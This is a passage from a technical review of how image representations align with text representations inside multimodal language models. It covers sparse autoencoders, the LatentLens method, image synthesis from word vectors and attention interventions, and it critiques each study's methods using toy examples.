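$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimises

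$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)$$

so the SAE has to rebuild the vector accurately while keeping the total activation low. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Some SAEs enforce sparsity in other ways. A Top-K SAE keeps only the $K$ largest activations, and a JumpReLU SAE sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero. To find out what a feature represents, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and often ask a language model to describe what they have in common.

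Suppose a residual stream vector has three numbers and the dictionary has four features: "dog" (1, 0, 0), "cat" (−1, 0, 0), "grass" (0, 1, 0) and "sky" (0, −1, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of the vector with each feature's direction, keeps results above 0.5 and sets the rest to zero. A sentence about a dog on a lawn produces the vector (4, 2, 1). "Dog" gets an activation of 4 and "grass" gets 2, so the SAE rebuilds the vector as (4, 2, 0). The squared error is 1, and half of the features are active.

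The dictionary of an SAE trained on text has directions only for features that occur in text activations. If an image vector is a sum of a few of these features, the SAE should reconstruct it accurately with few features active. Accurate reconstruction alone would not show that the vector is such a sum, because dictionaries used in practice have so many directions that a large number of them can approximate almost any vector.

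The test works best when the backbone is frozen, because a poor fit after fine-tuning might mean only that the dictionary is out of date.

### Three measures in a frozen model

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff and colleagues connected a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 to a frozen Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google chat model with 26 layers. As in LiMBeR, they trained only a linear connector, first on 595,000 image-caption pairs and then on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data. Each image gives 256 visual tokens, which precede the text.

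Despite its frozen backbone, the resulting model performs about as well as the original LLaVA, though worse than LLaVA-1.5. It scored 72.6% accuracy on POPE, compared with 69.2% for the original LLaVA and 87% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. On questions from GQA it scored 39.6%, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5.

The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B. Venhoff and colleagues preferred them to the logit lens, which they consider uninformative in the early layers, because each SAE describes the features of its own layer and could in principle detect alignment at any layer. The SAEs were trained on the base model rather than the chat version, so they may not fit the backbone perfectly even for text.

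The first measure is the reconstruction error at layer $l$, averaged over the $N$ visual tokens $v_i^l$:

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|v_i^l - \hat{v}_i^l\|_2^2$$

The second is the average share of the dictionary's $d_{\mathrm{sae}}$ features that are active:

$$S_l = \frac{1}{d_{\mathrm{sae}}}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|f_l(v_i^l)\|_0$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. The paper calls this measure "sparsity", although a lower value means a sparser code.

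The third measure tests whether the active features relate to the image. The researchers discarded features that activate on more than 5% of the images, or on more than 0.5% of the text originally used to describe the features. For each image, they then took the three features that activated most strongly at any visual token. GPT-4o judged whether the description of at least one of them strongly matched a concept in the image.

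They calculated the first two measures on 5,000 examples from the instruction data and the third on 1,000. As a baseline, they converted each example to plain text consisting of the words "Consider the following information:", followed by the answer and then the question. The answer contains the visual information the question asks for, so the baseline shows how the SAEs respond when that information is given as text.

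All three measures converged around layer 18. The reconstruction error and the share of active features fell in the middle-to-late layers, while the rate of matching descriptions rose steeply. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual representations are fully mapped onto language features in these layers and misaligned in earlier ones. They suggest that the image encoder's output fits the middle-to-late layers more naturally than the early ones.

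### What a poor reconstruction can mean

A visual token can fit the dictionary badly and still activate exactly the right features. The table applies the toy dictionary to four vectors.

| Vector | Active features | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Error divided by squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about a dog on grass: (4, 2, 1) | dog 4, grass 2 | (4, 2, 0) | 1 | 0.05 |
| Visual token, three times as long: (12, 6, 3) | dog 12, grass 6 | (12, 6, 0) | 9 | 0.05 |
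| Visual token with an offset of 5 in the third number: (4, 2, 6) | dog 4, grass 2 | (4, 2, 0) | 36 | 0.64 |
| Visual token with neither concept: (0, 0, 1) | none | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.00 |

"Dog" and "grass" are active in both the second and third vectors, but these vectors have larger errors than the text. The fourth has the same squared error as the text but contains neither concept.

The formula for $E_l$ does not adjust for vector length, so the second row is a concern. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) reports extremely long vectors inside language models at both text and image positions, with the longest at image positions. A few of these can dominate an average of squared errors. If the vector for one of 256 visual tokens is 100 times as long as the others and has the same relative error, it makes the average about 40 times as large. The errors for images and text could then converge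 because the vectors become more similar in length, even if the features at the image positions stay the same. Length also affects the share of active features, since a longer vector can push weak activations over their thresholds.

An offset is a vector that all visual tokens share, regardless of the image. An SAE trained on text may have no dictionary direction for it, and its fixed bias $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is fit to text. Subtracting the average visual token vector and adding the average text vector before running the SAE would show how much of the early error comes from an offset.

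Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, do make such a correction when comparing images and text. They subtract the average vector of 100 words from each text vector, and the average patch vector of a plain grey image from each image vector. They argue that components shared by all words would otherwise dominate the similarities. With this correction, they could synthesise recognisable images of some concepts from text vectors as early as layer 1 of Gemma 3 4B.

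Wybitul and colleagues also criticise reconstruction error and sparsity as "proxy metrics", because neither tracks a specific concept from layer to layer. The table supports this criticism, since neither measure depends on which features are active. However, they do not discuss the third measure, the match between feature descriptions and the image. This match is the strongest evidence, because an offset or a change in length would not by itself make the strongest features fit the picture.

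### What the descriptions can miss

The third measure has a different weakness in the early layers, where features may respond more to particular words or parts of words than to meanings. A feature described as "the word 'dog'" can activate on the text baseline, whose answer contains that word, and GPT-4o would count it as a match. A visual token has no spelling, so it is unlikely to activate a word-form feature even if it encodes a dog. The text baseline therefore does not correct for this problem and may make the gap in the early layers look larger.

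The comparison also pairs each visual token with text features from the same layer. Krojer and colleagues compared visual tokens with text vectors from many layers and found that visual tokens enter the backbone in a form that text reaches only later. If that is also true here, the same-layer pairing is wrong. One could test this by running the SAE for layer 8 or 12 on the connector's output. If it reconstructed the visual tokens well, using features that fit the image, the early mismatch would reflect a difference in depth rather than content.

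*Process then Retrieve* (2026) supports a similar interpretation. Replacing visual tokens at the input with the text tokens closest in meaning substantially increased attention to those positions throughout the backbone. The paper attributes this to visual tokens already being rich in meaning when they enter, while text tokens need more processing. But attention heads that learned from text may respond more to vectors in the format of text, so the increase does not show how much processing either kind of token needs.

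The steep rise in matches also depends on GPT-4o's judgement. A vague description, such as "outdoor scenes", fits many pictures, and later layers may have more features with vague descriptions. Pairing the descriptions with the wrong images would show how often GPT-4o finds a match by chance. Venhoff and colleagues describe no such control, although their restriction to rarely active features should exclude the vaguest features.

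### Adapting a text dictionary to images

Another approach is to take an SAE trained on text, continue training it on a VLM's activations, and see how far its features move. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* with LLaVA-MORE, whose backbone is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They started from Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs trained on the original language model, and continued training on activations from 50,000 image-question pairs. They trained separate versions on the image positions, the text positions, and both, along with a control trained on both from random weights.

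They measured the fraction of variance unexplained, usually defined as

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average vector. Dividing by the variance removes the overall scale of the vectors, and an SAE trained on image vectors can also learn their offset. Neither should therefore account for much of the error that remains.

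| Training positions | Starting point | Mean FVU | Highest FVU | Training vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama Scope | 0.005 | 0.037 | 3.2 million |
| Image | Llama Scope | 0.037 | 0.123 | 28.4 million |
| Both | Llama Scope | 0.032 | 0.123 | 31.6 million |
| Both | Random | 0.050 | 0.198 | 31.6 million |

The dictionary adapted to text reached a much lower error than the one adapted to images, despite having about a ninth as many training vectors. Naghashyar and colleagues then compared the direction of each feature before and after adaptation. Directions changed little at any layer in the dictionaries adapted to text, but in those adapted to images they rotated strongly in the shallow layers and stayed close to the original in the later ones.

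This matches the pattern in the frozen Gemma model, but with a fine-tuned backbone and a measure that accounts for length. Image vectors in shallow layers therefore seem to have a different structure from text vectors there. Some of the rotation could come from the much larger number of image vectors in training, but that number is the same at every layer, so it does not explain why the rotation occurs only in shallow layers.

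Visual representations can be structured differently from text representations and still contain interpretable concepts. When Rajaram and colleagues trained SAEs on image and text activations together, they found interpretable features for both, with little overlap between the two sets. A dictionary learned from text alone would therefore miss most image-specific features.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies the adaptation method to LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. Its main analysis uses only SAEs adapted to text positions, because training on visual tokens biases the dictionary towards the format of the connector's output. These SAEs can show how fine-tuning changes the way the model processes the question, but not when a concept forms at the image positions.

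### SAEs at one or two depths

Most other work with SAEs on VLMs covers too few layers to show where visual representations emerge. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained one SAE on the output of LLaVA-1.5's connector and another on layer 6 of its backbone. For several images, they mapped the patches on which features activated. The main regions were the same at both depths, and additional patches were active at layer 6. They interpret this as visual features persisting through the early layers instead of collapsing into abstract language, but describe the finding as preliminary and qualitative. The two SAEs have separate dictionaries, so activity on the same patches does not show that the patches encode the same thing at both depths.

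Olson and colleagues also looked for features that images and text share. They trained an SAE on activations from the middle of the backbone, asked LLaVA-1.5 a text question such as "What is a clock?", and recorded the most active features. They then showed the model a picture of a clock, asked for a description, and recorded the features active in its response. The two sets overlapped for nearly every class they examined. But the response is text and probably mentions a clock, so the sets would overlap even if the image positions shared no features with text.

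Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, group features into broader concepts by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This can place "truck" and "jeep" under "vehicle". On ImageNet activations from layer 39 of LLaVA-1.5-13B's 40-layer backbone, features in the same group had an average similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the best existing method. For the other two models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, the activations come from the image encoder, so those results do not concern the language model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) examines image positions inside the Gemma-4 E2B backbone, but only at layer 26 of 35.

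### Spatial features after fine-tuning

Naghashyar and colleagues used their text-position SAEs to look for features that fine-tuning had repurposed for vision, especially for spatial relations such as "above" and "left of". From more than a million features, they selected those that had changed direction most and were active when LLaVA-MORE answered questions about images. About 5% met both conditions, most of them in the middle layers.

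They kept the features that activated more often on spatial questions than on general ones. To exclude features that respond only to words in the question, they replaced each question with a neutral prompt, such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image", and discarded features that stopped activating. This removes features tied to a single word like "left", but a feature that responds to spatial language in general could survive, since the neutral prompt also asks about positions.

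To test whether the model uses a feature, they removed its direction $v$, a vector of length 1, from the residual stream at the text positions:

$$y \leftarrow y - (y^\top v)\,v$$

They measured how removing features affected accuracy on Visual Spatial Reasoning, a dataset that pairs images with statements about where objects are. They tested each feature only on examples of the relation it seemed to encode. Removing an "above" feature at layer 7 lowered accuracy by 15.5 percentage points, while removing random features from the same layer lowered it by 0.9. The six features with the largest effects were in layers 7 to 18 of 32, and removing each one lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points. None of these six removals lowered accuracy on general yes/no questions by more than one point.

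The model uses these directions to judge spatial statements, but the statements contain words like "above", so removing a feature at the text positions might prevent the model from processing the word rather than from locating the objects. A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that the image matters. The researchers replaced all visual tokens at the input with an average token and estimated how the change propagated to each feature. The estimated effects peaked in the middle layers and passed through a few attention heads. One head in layer 13 contributed to several features and attended to the relevant objects in the picture.

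It is less certain that fine-tuning created the spatial features. A feature's direction can change because the language model changed or because the SAE received new data, in this case short questions about pictures instead of general text. Adapting the same SAEs to the original Llama 3.1, using the same questions without images, would separate the two causes. Naghashyar and colleagues report no such control. If the features changed direction just as much in a model never trained on images, they would reflect how a language model represents spatial questions rather than what it learned from images.

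## Comparing image representations with text inside the model

In the frozen Gemma model, text features fit visual tokens from the same layer only at about layer 18 of 26 and later. Krojer and colleagues instead compared visual tokens with word vectors taken from many layers as the model read real sentences, and found that most visual tokens had a fitting match from the backbone's input onward. Wybitul and colleagues generated images from word vectors and found matches for some concepts as early as layer 1. Together, these results are good evidence that image and text representations correspond early. The correspondence is only partial, but it gets stronger with depth.

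### Looking up words in context

The simplest way to compare a visual token with text is to find the closest entries in the backbone's table of input embeddings. These vectors contain no context, so "bank" has the same one in "river bank" and "bank loan". Attention adds the context in later layers. LatentLens, the method that Krojer and colleagues introduced, compares visual tokens with these later vectors:

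1. Run 2.99 million phrases through the language model without any images. The phrases come from Visual Genome, a collection of short descriptions of regions in photographs.
2. Store the vectors of the words at eight layers (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end), keeping at most 20 vectors per vocabulary entry at each layer.
3. Run an image through the VLM and calculate the cosine similarity between a visual token and every stored vector.
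4. Return the five most similar words, along with their phrases.

If $h_i^l$ is the visual token at position $i$ and layer $l$, and $r_{j,t}^m$ is the stored vector for word $t$ of phrase $j$ at layer $m$, the similarity is

$$s = \frac{h_i^l \cdot r_{j,t}^m}{\|h_i^l\|\,\|r_{j,t}^m\|}$$

The layers $l$ and $m$ can differ, so a visual token at the input can match a word's representation from layer 8. For one patch of a church tower, the closest match was "clocks" in a phrase about a large tower with clocks.

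Suppose an image patch showing a dog enters the language model as the vector (2, 1, 0, 4). The first two numbers encode meaning, the third is used only for text, and the fourth only for images.

| Stored word | Layer | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1 | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 |
| "dog" in "a brown dog" | 8 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 0.49 |
| "cat" in "a sleeping cat" | 8 | (−2, 1, 0, 0) | −0.29 |
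| "grass" in "long green grass" | 8 | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0.22 |
| "dog" in "a brown dog" | 24 | (1, 1, 3, 0) | 0.20 |

The nearest neighbour is "dog" at layer 8, even though the image-only fourth number accounts for 76% of the patch's squared length.

### How often the words fit

Krojer and colleagues tested six existing VLMs and nine of their own with frozen backbones. Each of the nine combines one vision encoder (CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2) with one language model (OLMo-7B, Llama 3 8B or Qwen2-7B), using a connector trained on detailed captions. They sampled 100 patches per model, which gives each score a sampling error of about five percentage points.

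GPT-5 was again the judge. Its input was the five closest words, without their phrases, and the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one of the words named something in the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the image.

On average across all 15 models and the layers tested, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% using input embeddings and 24% using the logit lens. In the nine frozen models, LatentLens scores were mostly between 60% and 85% at every layer. The input-embedding scores depended heavily on the backbone, ranging from 34% to 62% with OLMo and staying below 20% with Qwen2. A poor match with the input embeddings is therefore weak evidence that a visual token lacks recognisable content.

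Scores for the existing VLMs varied more. Molmo-7B-D averaged 86% and Molmo-72B 78%, while LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 55–62%. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, averaged 33–35%. Size alone can't explain these low scores, since Molmo-72B is larger than both. Krojer and colleagues attribute the Molmo scores to an OLMo backbone, but these two Molmo models are built on Qwen2. Training data may be a better explanation, because the nine frozen models were trained on the same caption collection as Molmo.

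To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves. GPT-5 agreed with them 84.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.68:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which these figures imply was about 51%. A kappa of 0.68 is fairly good, but it is calculated over all three lenses together, so GPT-5 could still be more lenient with one of them.

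### Generic words and stricter tests

A larger problem is that words like "white" or "background" fit many pictures. Like the SAE study, Krojer and colleagues report no test with mismatched images, and they report none with a completely untrained connector. The least-trained connector they tested had completed 100 of its 12,000 training steps, and 12% of visual tokens were interpretable with it.

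That is a low baseline, but an almost untrained connector may produce vectors whose nearest neighbours are not scene words. The researchers' changes to the training of the OLMo and CLIP model give a better indication. The table's last column gives how many of a token's five nearest words matched those in the original model.

| Change to training | Interpretable tokens | Words shared with the original |
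|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Linear connector | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Backbone trained as well | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Answering "top" or "bottom" instead of captioning | 38.1% | 0.0 |
| Same task, backbone trained as well | 42.1% | 0.0 |

In the "top" or "bottom" task, the model only had to locate an object. Its visual tokens lost all overlap with the original words, and those that still counted as interpretable matched a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". So generic words alone can produce a score of about 38%. The frozen models score well above this, but the two larger VLMs score only 33–35%. The result also suggests that training on language produces the alignment, since the encoder and the language model were the same in both cases.

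The corpus-size test suggests something similar. With 10% of the stored vectors, the average score across three models was 72.5%, about the same as with all of them (71.6%). It fell to 67.3% with 1% and to 58.4% with 0.1%, which leaves only a few thousand vectors. The method therefore doesn't depend on finding one perfect phrase among millions, but many of the matches must be broad if a few thousand words are enough for most patches.

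Matching exact labels gives much lower numbers. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, looked up the five closest input embeddings for patches inside the bounding boxes of COCO objects. At the input, the object's label was among the five for only about 2% of these patches. The share rose quickly and levelled off at around 10% after layer 7. Exact-label counts like this one understate what the patches encode, while GPT-5's acceptance of loosely related words may overstate it.

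Fan and colleagues also found that about 40% of visual tokens carry no meaning specific to the image. Some are nearly identical in every picture, and others form a large cluster far from any text. Removing the clustered tokens, about 30% of all visual tokens, from LLaVA-1.5-7B raised its average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. The remaining 60% is close to the LatentLens score for that model, although the two studies may not have identified the same tokens.

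### The leap to the middle layers

Visual tokens at the input mostly resemble text representations from the middle layers, which Krojer and colleagues call the mid-layer leap. In the OLMo and SigLIP model, most of the input tokens' nearest neighbours came from layer 8, and from about layer 8 onward, visual tokens matched text from their own layer. In the Qwen2 and SigLIP model, the closest text was always from layer 16, whichever layer the visual token came from. All six existing VLMs also showed the leap, though in Qwen2-VL-7B it was only to layer 4.

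The method stores text representations from only eight layers, so the exact layer that a visual token matches best is uncertain. A token that best matches layer 11, for example, would appear to match layer 8 or 16. The stored vectors also exclude the input embeddings, but a separate test compares visual tokens with those.

The leap makes sense because an image patch already has context from the encoder, whereas a word acquires its context over the backbone's first few layers. In the frozen models, a text token's similarity to its own input vector often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while a visual token's often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers.

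Part of this stability comes from the length of the vectors. Visual token vectors were often 10 to 100 times as long as text token vectors. If a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1 to a vector of length 2, the result has a similarity of 0.89 with the original, compared with 0.99995 if the original has length 100. Fan and colleagues tested this by shrinking the visual tokens to a hundredth of their length. The early layers then changed them about as much as text, and the model understood images less well. They conclude that the connector produces long vectors so that visual tokens bypass the early layers. But the model had never been trained on short visual tokens, so its errors don't prove that early processing is harmful.

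In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) had visual tokens skip the first six layers and still kept more than 90% of performance, which is consistent with the leap.

The leap could also explain why the SAEs fit image representations poorly in early layers even though those representations already carry meaning, since each SAE learned only from text at its own layer. This probably explains only part of the delay. In the frozen models, the leap lands at relative depths of roughly 0.25 to 0.57, whereas the SAE measures converged at 0.69. If this depth mismatch were the only problem, the SAEs should have fitted somewhat earlier. The models and connectors differ, but an image-specific component, like the fourth number in the toy example, could account for the rest of the delay.

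The training history shows that visual tokens can match text at the input without matching it in deeper layers. After 1,000 steps, 67% of visual tokens were interpretable in layers 0 and 1 but only 17% in the deeper layers. The frozen backbone was apparently turning text-like inputs into vectors that no longer resembled relevant words. By step 6,000, about 75% were interpretable at every depth. The connector therefore learned to produce the flat curves seen in the finished models.

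Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the matches affect the model's behaviour, and their results suggest that a visual token can resemble a fitting word without helping the model describe the picture well. Models with the DINOv2 encoder had about as many interpretable tokens as the others, but GPT-4o rated their captions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 to 7.1 for models with CLIP or SigLIP.

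### Similar meanings in separate regions

A visual token can have a fitting nearest neighbour even when the two are not very similar. In several of the frozen models, the highest similarities at layer 16 clustered around 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4. A similarity of 0.4 is far above chance, since two random vectors of 4,096 numbers have a similarity of about 0.02, but it means that only 16% of the visual token's squared length lies along the direction of its closest word. The similarities typically increased in deeper layers. The LatentLens results are therefore consistent with the SAE results in showing that visual tokens become more text-like with depth, although the share with a fitting neighbour hardly changes.

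*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong et al., 2026) found by another method that image and text vectors stay separate through much of the backbone. The study took vectors from a model built on Qwen2.5-0.5B and reduced them to the three dimensions in which they vary most. In the middle layers, image and text vectors formed separate narrow cones, which merged only by the final layers. Three dimensions can show the largest differences between image and text vectors while hiding smaller differences between concepts, such as dogs and cats. Image and text vectors could therefore occupy separate regions and still arrange concepts in the same way within them.

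Comparing whole vectors can miss correspondences between modalities. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings with text descriptions, such as an angry voice with "The speaker feels angry". For emotion, gender and spoken language, whether the labels matched explained less than 2% of the variation in whole-vector similarity, because some labels were similar to almost everything. Comparing only the neurons most specific to each label raised the share to between 9% and 92%, depending on the model and task. LatentLens compares whole vectors without removing shared components, so it may miss some correspondences between image and text.

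A different approach is to ask whether images and text have the same neighbours, without requiring their vectors to be close. Palacios and colleagues gave VLMs a question with an image, and then the same question with a caption in place of the image. They compared the vectors at the last position using a measure called information imbalance:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{img}\to\mathrm{text}} = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^{\mathrm{text}}$$

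Each of the $N$ image prompts has a nearest neighbour, the other image prompt most similar to it. The rank $r_i^{\mathrm{text}}$ is that neighbour's position in the list of prompts most similar to prompt $i$ when captions replace the images. With 3,000 prompts, an average rank of 150 gives a value of 0.1. If the image and caption neighbours are unrelated, the average rank is about 1,500 and the value is 1.

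After instruction tuning, image and caption prompts predicted each other's neighbours best around layers 16–22 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, 8–13 in InternVL2-8B and 6–13 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Answers form at the last position in these layers, so this result is consistent with early matches at the image positions. Both versions of a prompt contain the same question, which could by itself make their neighbours similar, but this doesn't explain why the agreement increased after instruction tuning, because the question was also the same before.

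### Generating an image from a word

Wybitul and colleagues started with a word and searched for an image that the VLM represents in the same way. Their main model was Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They took the vector for a word such as "giraffe" at a chosen layer and corrected it for what all words share. They then adjusted a plain grey image over 600 steps to make its representation at that layer point in the same direction as the corrected word vector.

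Changing pixels freely tends to produce noise that exploits quirks of one model. To avoid this, the researchers built the image from components $p_r$ at many resolutions, from 8 by 8 pixels to 448 by 448:

$$I = I_{\mathrm{grey}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\sum_r U(p_r)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\cos\left(\mathrm{rep}_l(w),\, \mathrm{rep}_l(A(I))\right)$$

The function $U$ enlarges each component to full size, and $A$ shifts the image randomly and adds noise. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is lowest when the representations of the word $w$ and the image point in the same direction. As a final test, GPT-5 had to recognise the resulting image. GPT-5 played no part in the optimisation, so it should not recognise a pattern that works only on Gemma.

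The researchers tested more than 100 concepts at seven layers. They asked GPT-5 either an open question about what the image showed or a question with a hint, such as "What animal is in the image". The approximate recognition rates at layer 1 were:

| Category | Concepts | With hint | Without hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 10 | over 50% | 45% |
| Seasons | 4 | 70% | almost none |
| Activities | 10 | 50% | 15% |
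| Celebrations | 6 | 30% | almost none |

Only animals were reliably recognisable without a hint. Wybitul and colleagues argue that hints leave too many possible answers for guessing to matter. That is reasonable for animals but not for seasons, where a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Random guessing on all four season images would get at least three right about 5% of the time. The result for animals is much stronger, although it rests on about five successes in ten images.

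Famous people and nationalities were almost never recognisable at any layer. The method can't distinguish a lack of alignment from a failure to draw a convincing face. The results therefore set a lower limit on how many concepts align.

Some images contained written text describing the concept instead of depicting an object. The researchers did not count these images but note that they were common among the successful objects and cities. In those cases, the word's vector matches the model's representation of writing. That is still a correspondence between image and text, but it doesn't show that a picture of a radio aligns with the word "radio".

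### The drop at layers 15 and 20

In Gemma 3, recognition fell sharply at layers 15 and 20 for nearly every category that had been recognized at earlier layers. It partly recovered at layers 25 and 30 for animals, celebrations and cities. Taken at face value, this would mean that image and text representations align in the early layers, separate in the middle layers and align again later.

The method of combining patches is a more likely source of the problem, though not because of the weights it uses. Wybitul and colleagues gave more weight to patches near the centre and to those most similar to the word. At layer 1, if two patches were equally far from the centre, one with a similarity 0.01 higher would get about seven times the weight. When they used a simple average instead, recognition of animals at layer 1 fell to 35%, but the drop in the middle remained.

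In a more informative test, the researchers compared the vectors for "apple" and "orange" with 100 real photographs of each fruit and 100 images of random noise. When they averaged the patches, both words were closer to noise than to any of the photographs between about layers 15 and 22. When they used only the best-matching patch of each photograph, the correct fruit still had the higher similarity at every layer, though only narrowly in the middle layers. Gemma's middle layers therefore seem to retain the correspondence between word and image in individual patches, but averaging hides it.

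InternVL3-8B showed no such drop for animals, so the drop may be specific to Gemma 3. A layer-by-layer curve from this method depends both on how closely images and text align at each layer and on how well the optimisation works there.

### Optimised images and ordinary photographs

The synthesis experiment shows that at least one recognisable image of a giraffe points towards the word "giraffe" at layer 1. This is more surprising than finding a word for an existing picture, because the search started from grey and its only information about what giraffes look like came through the model. But the procedure looks for whatever maximises the similarity, so an ordinary photograph of a giraffe might have a much weaker match or none.

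The fruit photographs are the only direct test of this in the study. In Gemma's early and late layers, photographs of apples were more similar to "apple" than photographs of oranges were, and the reverse held for "orange". In InternVL3-8B, this was true at all layers. The differences were statistically significant, but the similarities fluctuated and were sometimes negative. Colour could also explain the result, since "orange" names a colour in the photographs. Repeating the test with pairs such as "horse" and "cow" would show whether the result holds for objects that differ less in colour.

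LatentLens gives independent support, because it uses ordinary images and finds fitting words for most patches. But Wybitul and colleagues matched images to text at the same layer, whereas visual tokens in the LatentLens experiments usually matched text from later layers best. Both results can be true, because an image can match text at layer 1 and still match text from a later layer better. Removing the averages before the comparison may also reveal a same-layer match that is weak in the raw vectors.

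Training may also explain why alignment appeared at layer 1 in Gemma 3, whose backbone had learned from images, but at layer 18 in the SAE study, whose backbone had not. However, Krojer and colleagues found early matches with frozen backbones too.

### Stable image vectors and late attention

*Process then Retrieve* proposes that the model processes the text first and draws on the image later, because visual tokens are already rich in meaning at the input. The main experiments used 100 to 200 images and PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers.

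The evidence that patches carry meaning in the early layers is weak. The researchers chose a patch by hand, such as one showing a blueberry in a bowl of fruit, and found that its nearest neighbours among the other patches came from visually related regions. This shows that similar patches have similar vectors, which could be due to the encoder alone. The test does not compare patches with text, so the paper relies on the LatentLens results for that comparison.

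For later layers, the paper measures the similarity between each visual token and the same token one layer later. This similarity stayed high through layer 10 and then declined gradually, reaching about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15. Small changes between layers can still add up to a large total change. If each step has a similarity of 0.95 and changes the vector in a new direction, the similarity after ten steps is 0.60.

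In another experiment, the researchers copied vectors from early layers into the last three and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's output changed.

| Model | Layers copied | Change from image positions | Change from text positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B (18 layers) | 2–4 into 15–17 | 0.20 | 34.23 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B (28 layers) | 2–4 into 25–27 | 0.01 | 11.36 |
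| PaliGemma2-10B (42 layers) | 2–4 into 39–41 | 0.28 | 40.89 |

The paper concludes that visual representations hardly change through the backbone. But copying early vectors into later layers at the image positions would also leave the output unchanged if the model had already stopped using those positions, as the experiments on LLaVA-NeXT suggest. The comparison with text is uneven too, because the text positions include the last one, from which the model predicts its answer. Copying an early vector there directly erases the answer.

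The remaining evidence for late integration comes from attention. In PaliGemma-3B, average attention from the last position to visual tokens peaked at 0.0013 in layer 16, while text tokens received between 0.0047 and 0.0061. An average of 0.0005 per token would give the image's 1,024 tokens about half of all the available attention. The reported peak would give them more than 100%, so the paper must calculate its averages in some other way, and the averages can't show how much the model relies on the image overall.

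In Qwen2-VL-2B, attention from image positions to text was zero. The causal mask produces this result whenever the image comes before the text, but the paper interprets it as a bias towards text.

The ICLR 2026 version of *Process then Retrieve* reports significant cross-modal alignment only in the final layers. None of the measures in the later version compares image vectors with text vectors layer by layer, so "alignment" there refers to when the image and text streams appear to interact.

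## Skipping layers, blocking attention and steering

A visual token can resemble a fitting word at a layer where the model does not use it. To find out what the model uses, researchers change the computation at chosen layers and check whether the answer changes. In several VLMs, visual tokens can skip the first few layers of the backbone with little loss in performance, and the layers that matter most for getting visual information to the text lie between about a quarter and just under half of the way through. These results support the view that images are usable early. In at least one model, however, the backbone has to process the image positions for several layers before the text positions need to attend to them.

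### What each intervention removes

Attention knockout stops chosen positions from reading chosen other positions. It works by adding entries to the mask $M$ in the attention formula:

$$M_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{for } i \in T,\ j \in V$$

Here $T$ is the set of text positions and $V$ is the set of image positions. The softmax gives these entries zero weight and scales up the other weights in each row so that they still add up to 1. The image positions still attend to each other.

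Layer skipping includes the same block and also stops the backbone from processing the image positions. If the skipped range runs from layer $l$ to layer $l'$, the researcher copies each visual token across it unchanged:

$$h_i^{l'} = h_i^{l} \quad \text{for } i \in V$$

The text positions still go through every layer.

Suppose the input has two image patches, one question word and a last position. Each cell of the table gives the attention weights on those four positions, in that order.

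| Receiving position | Normal | Attention knockout | Layer skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | vector copied |
| Patch 2 | 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | vector copied |
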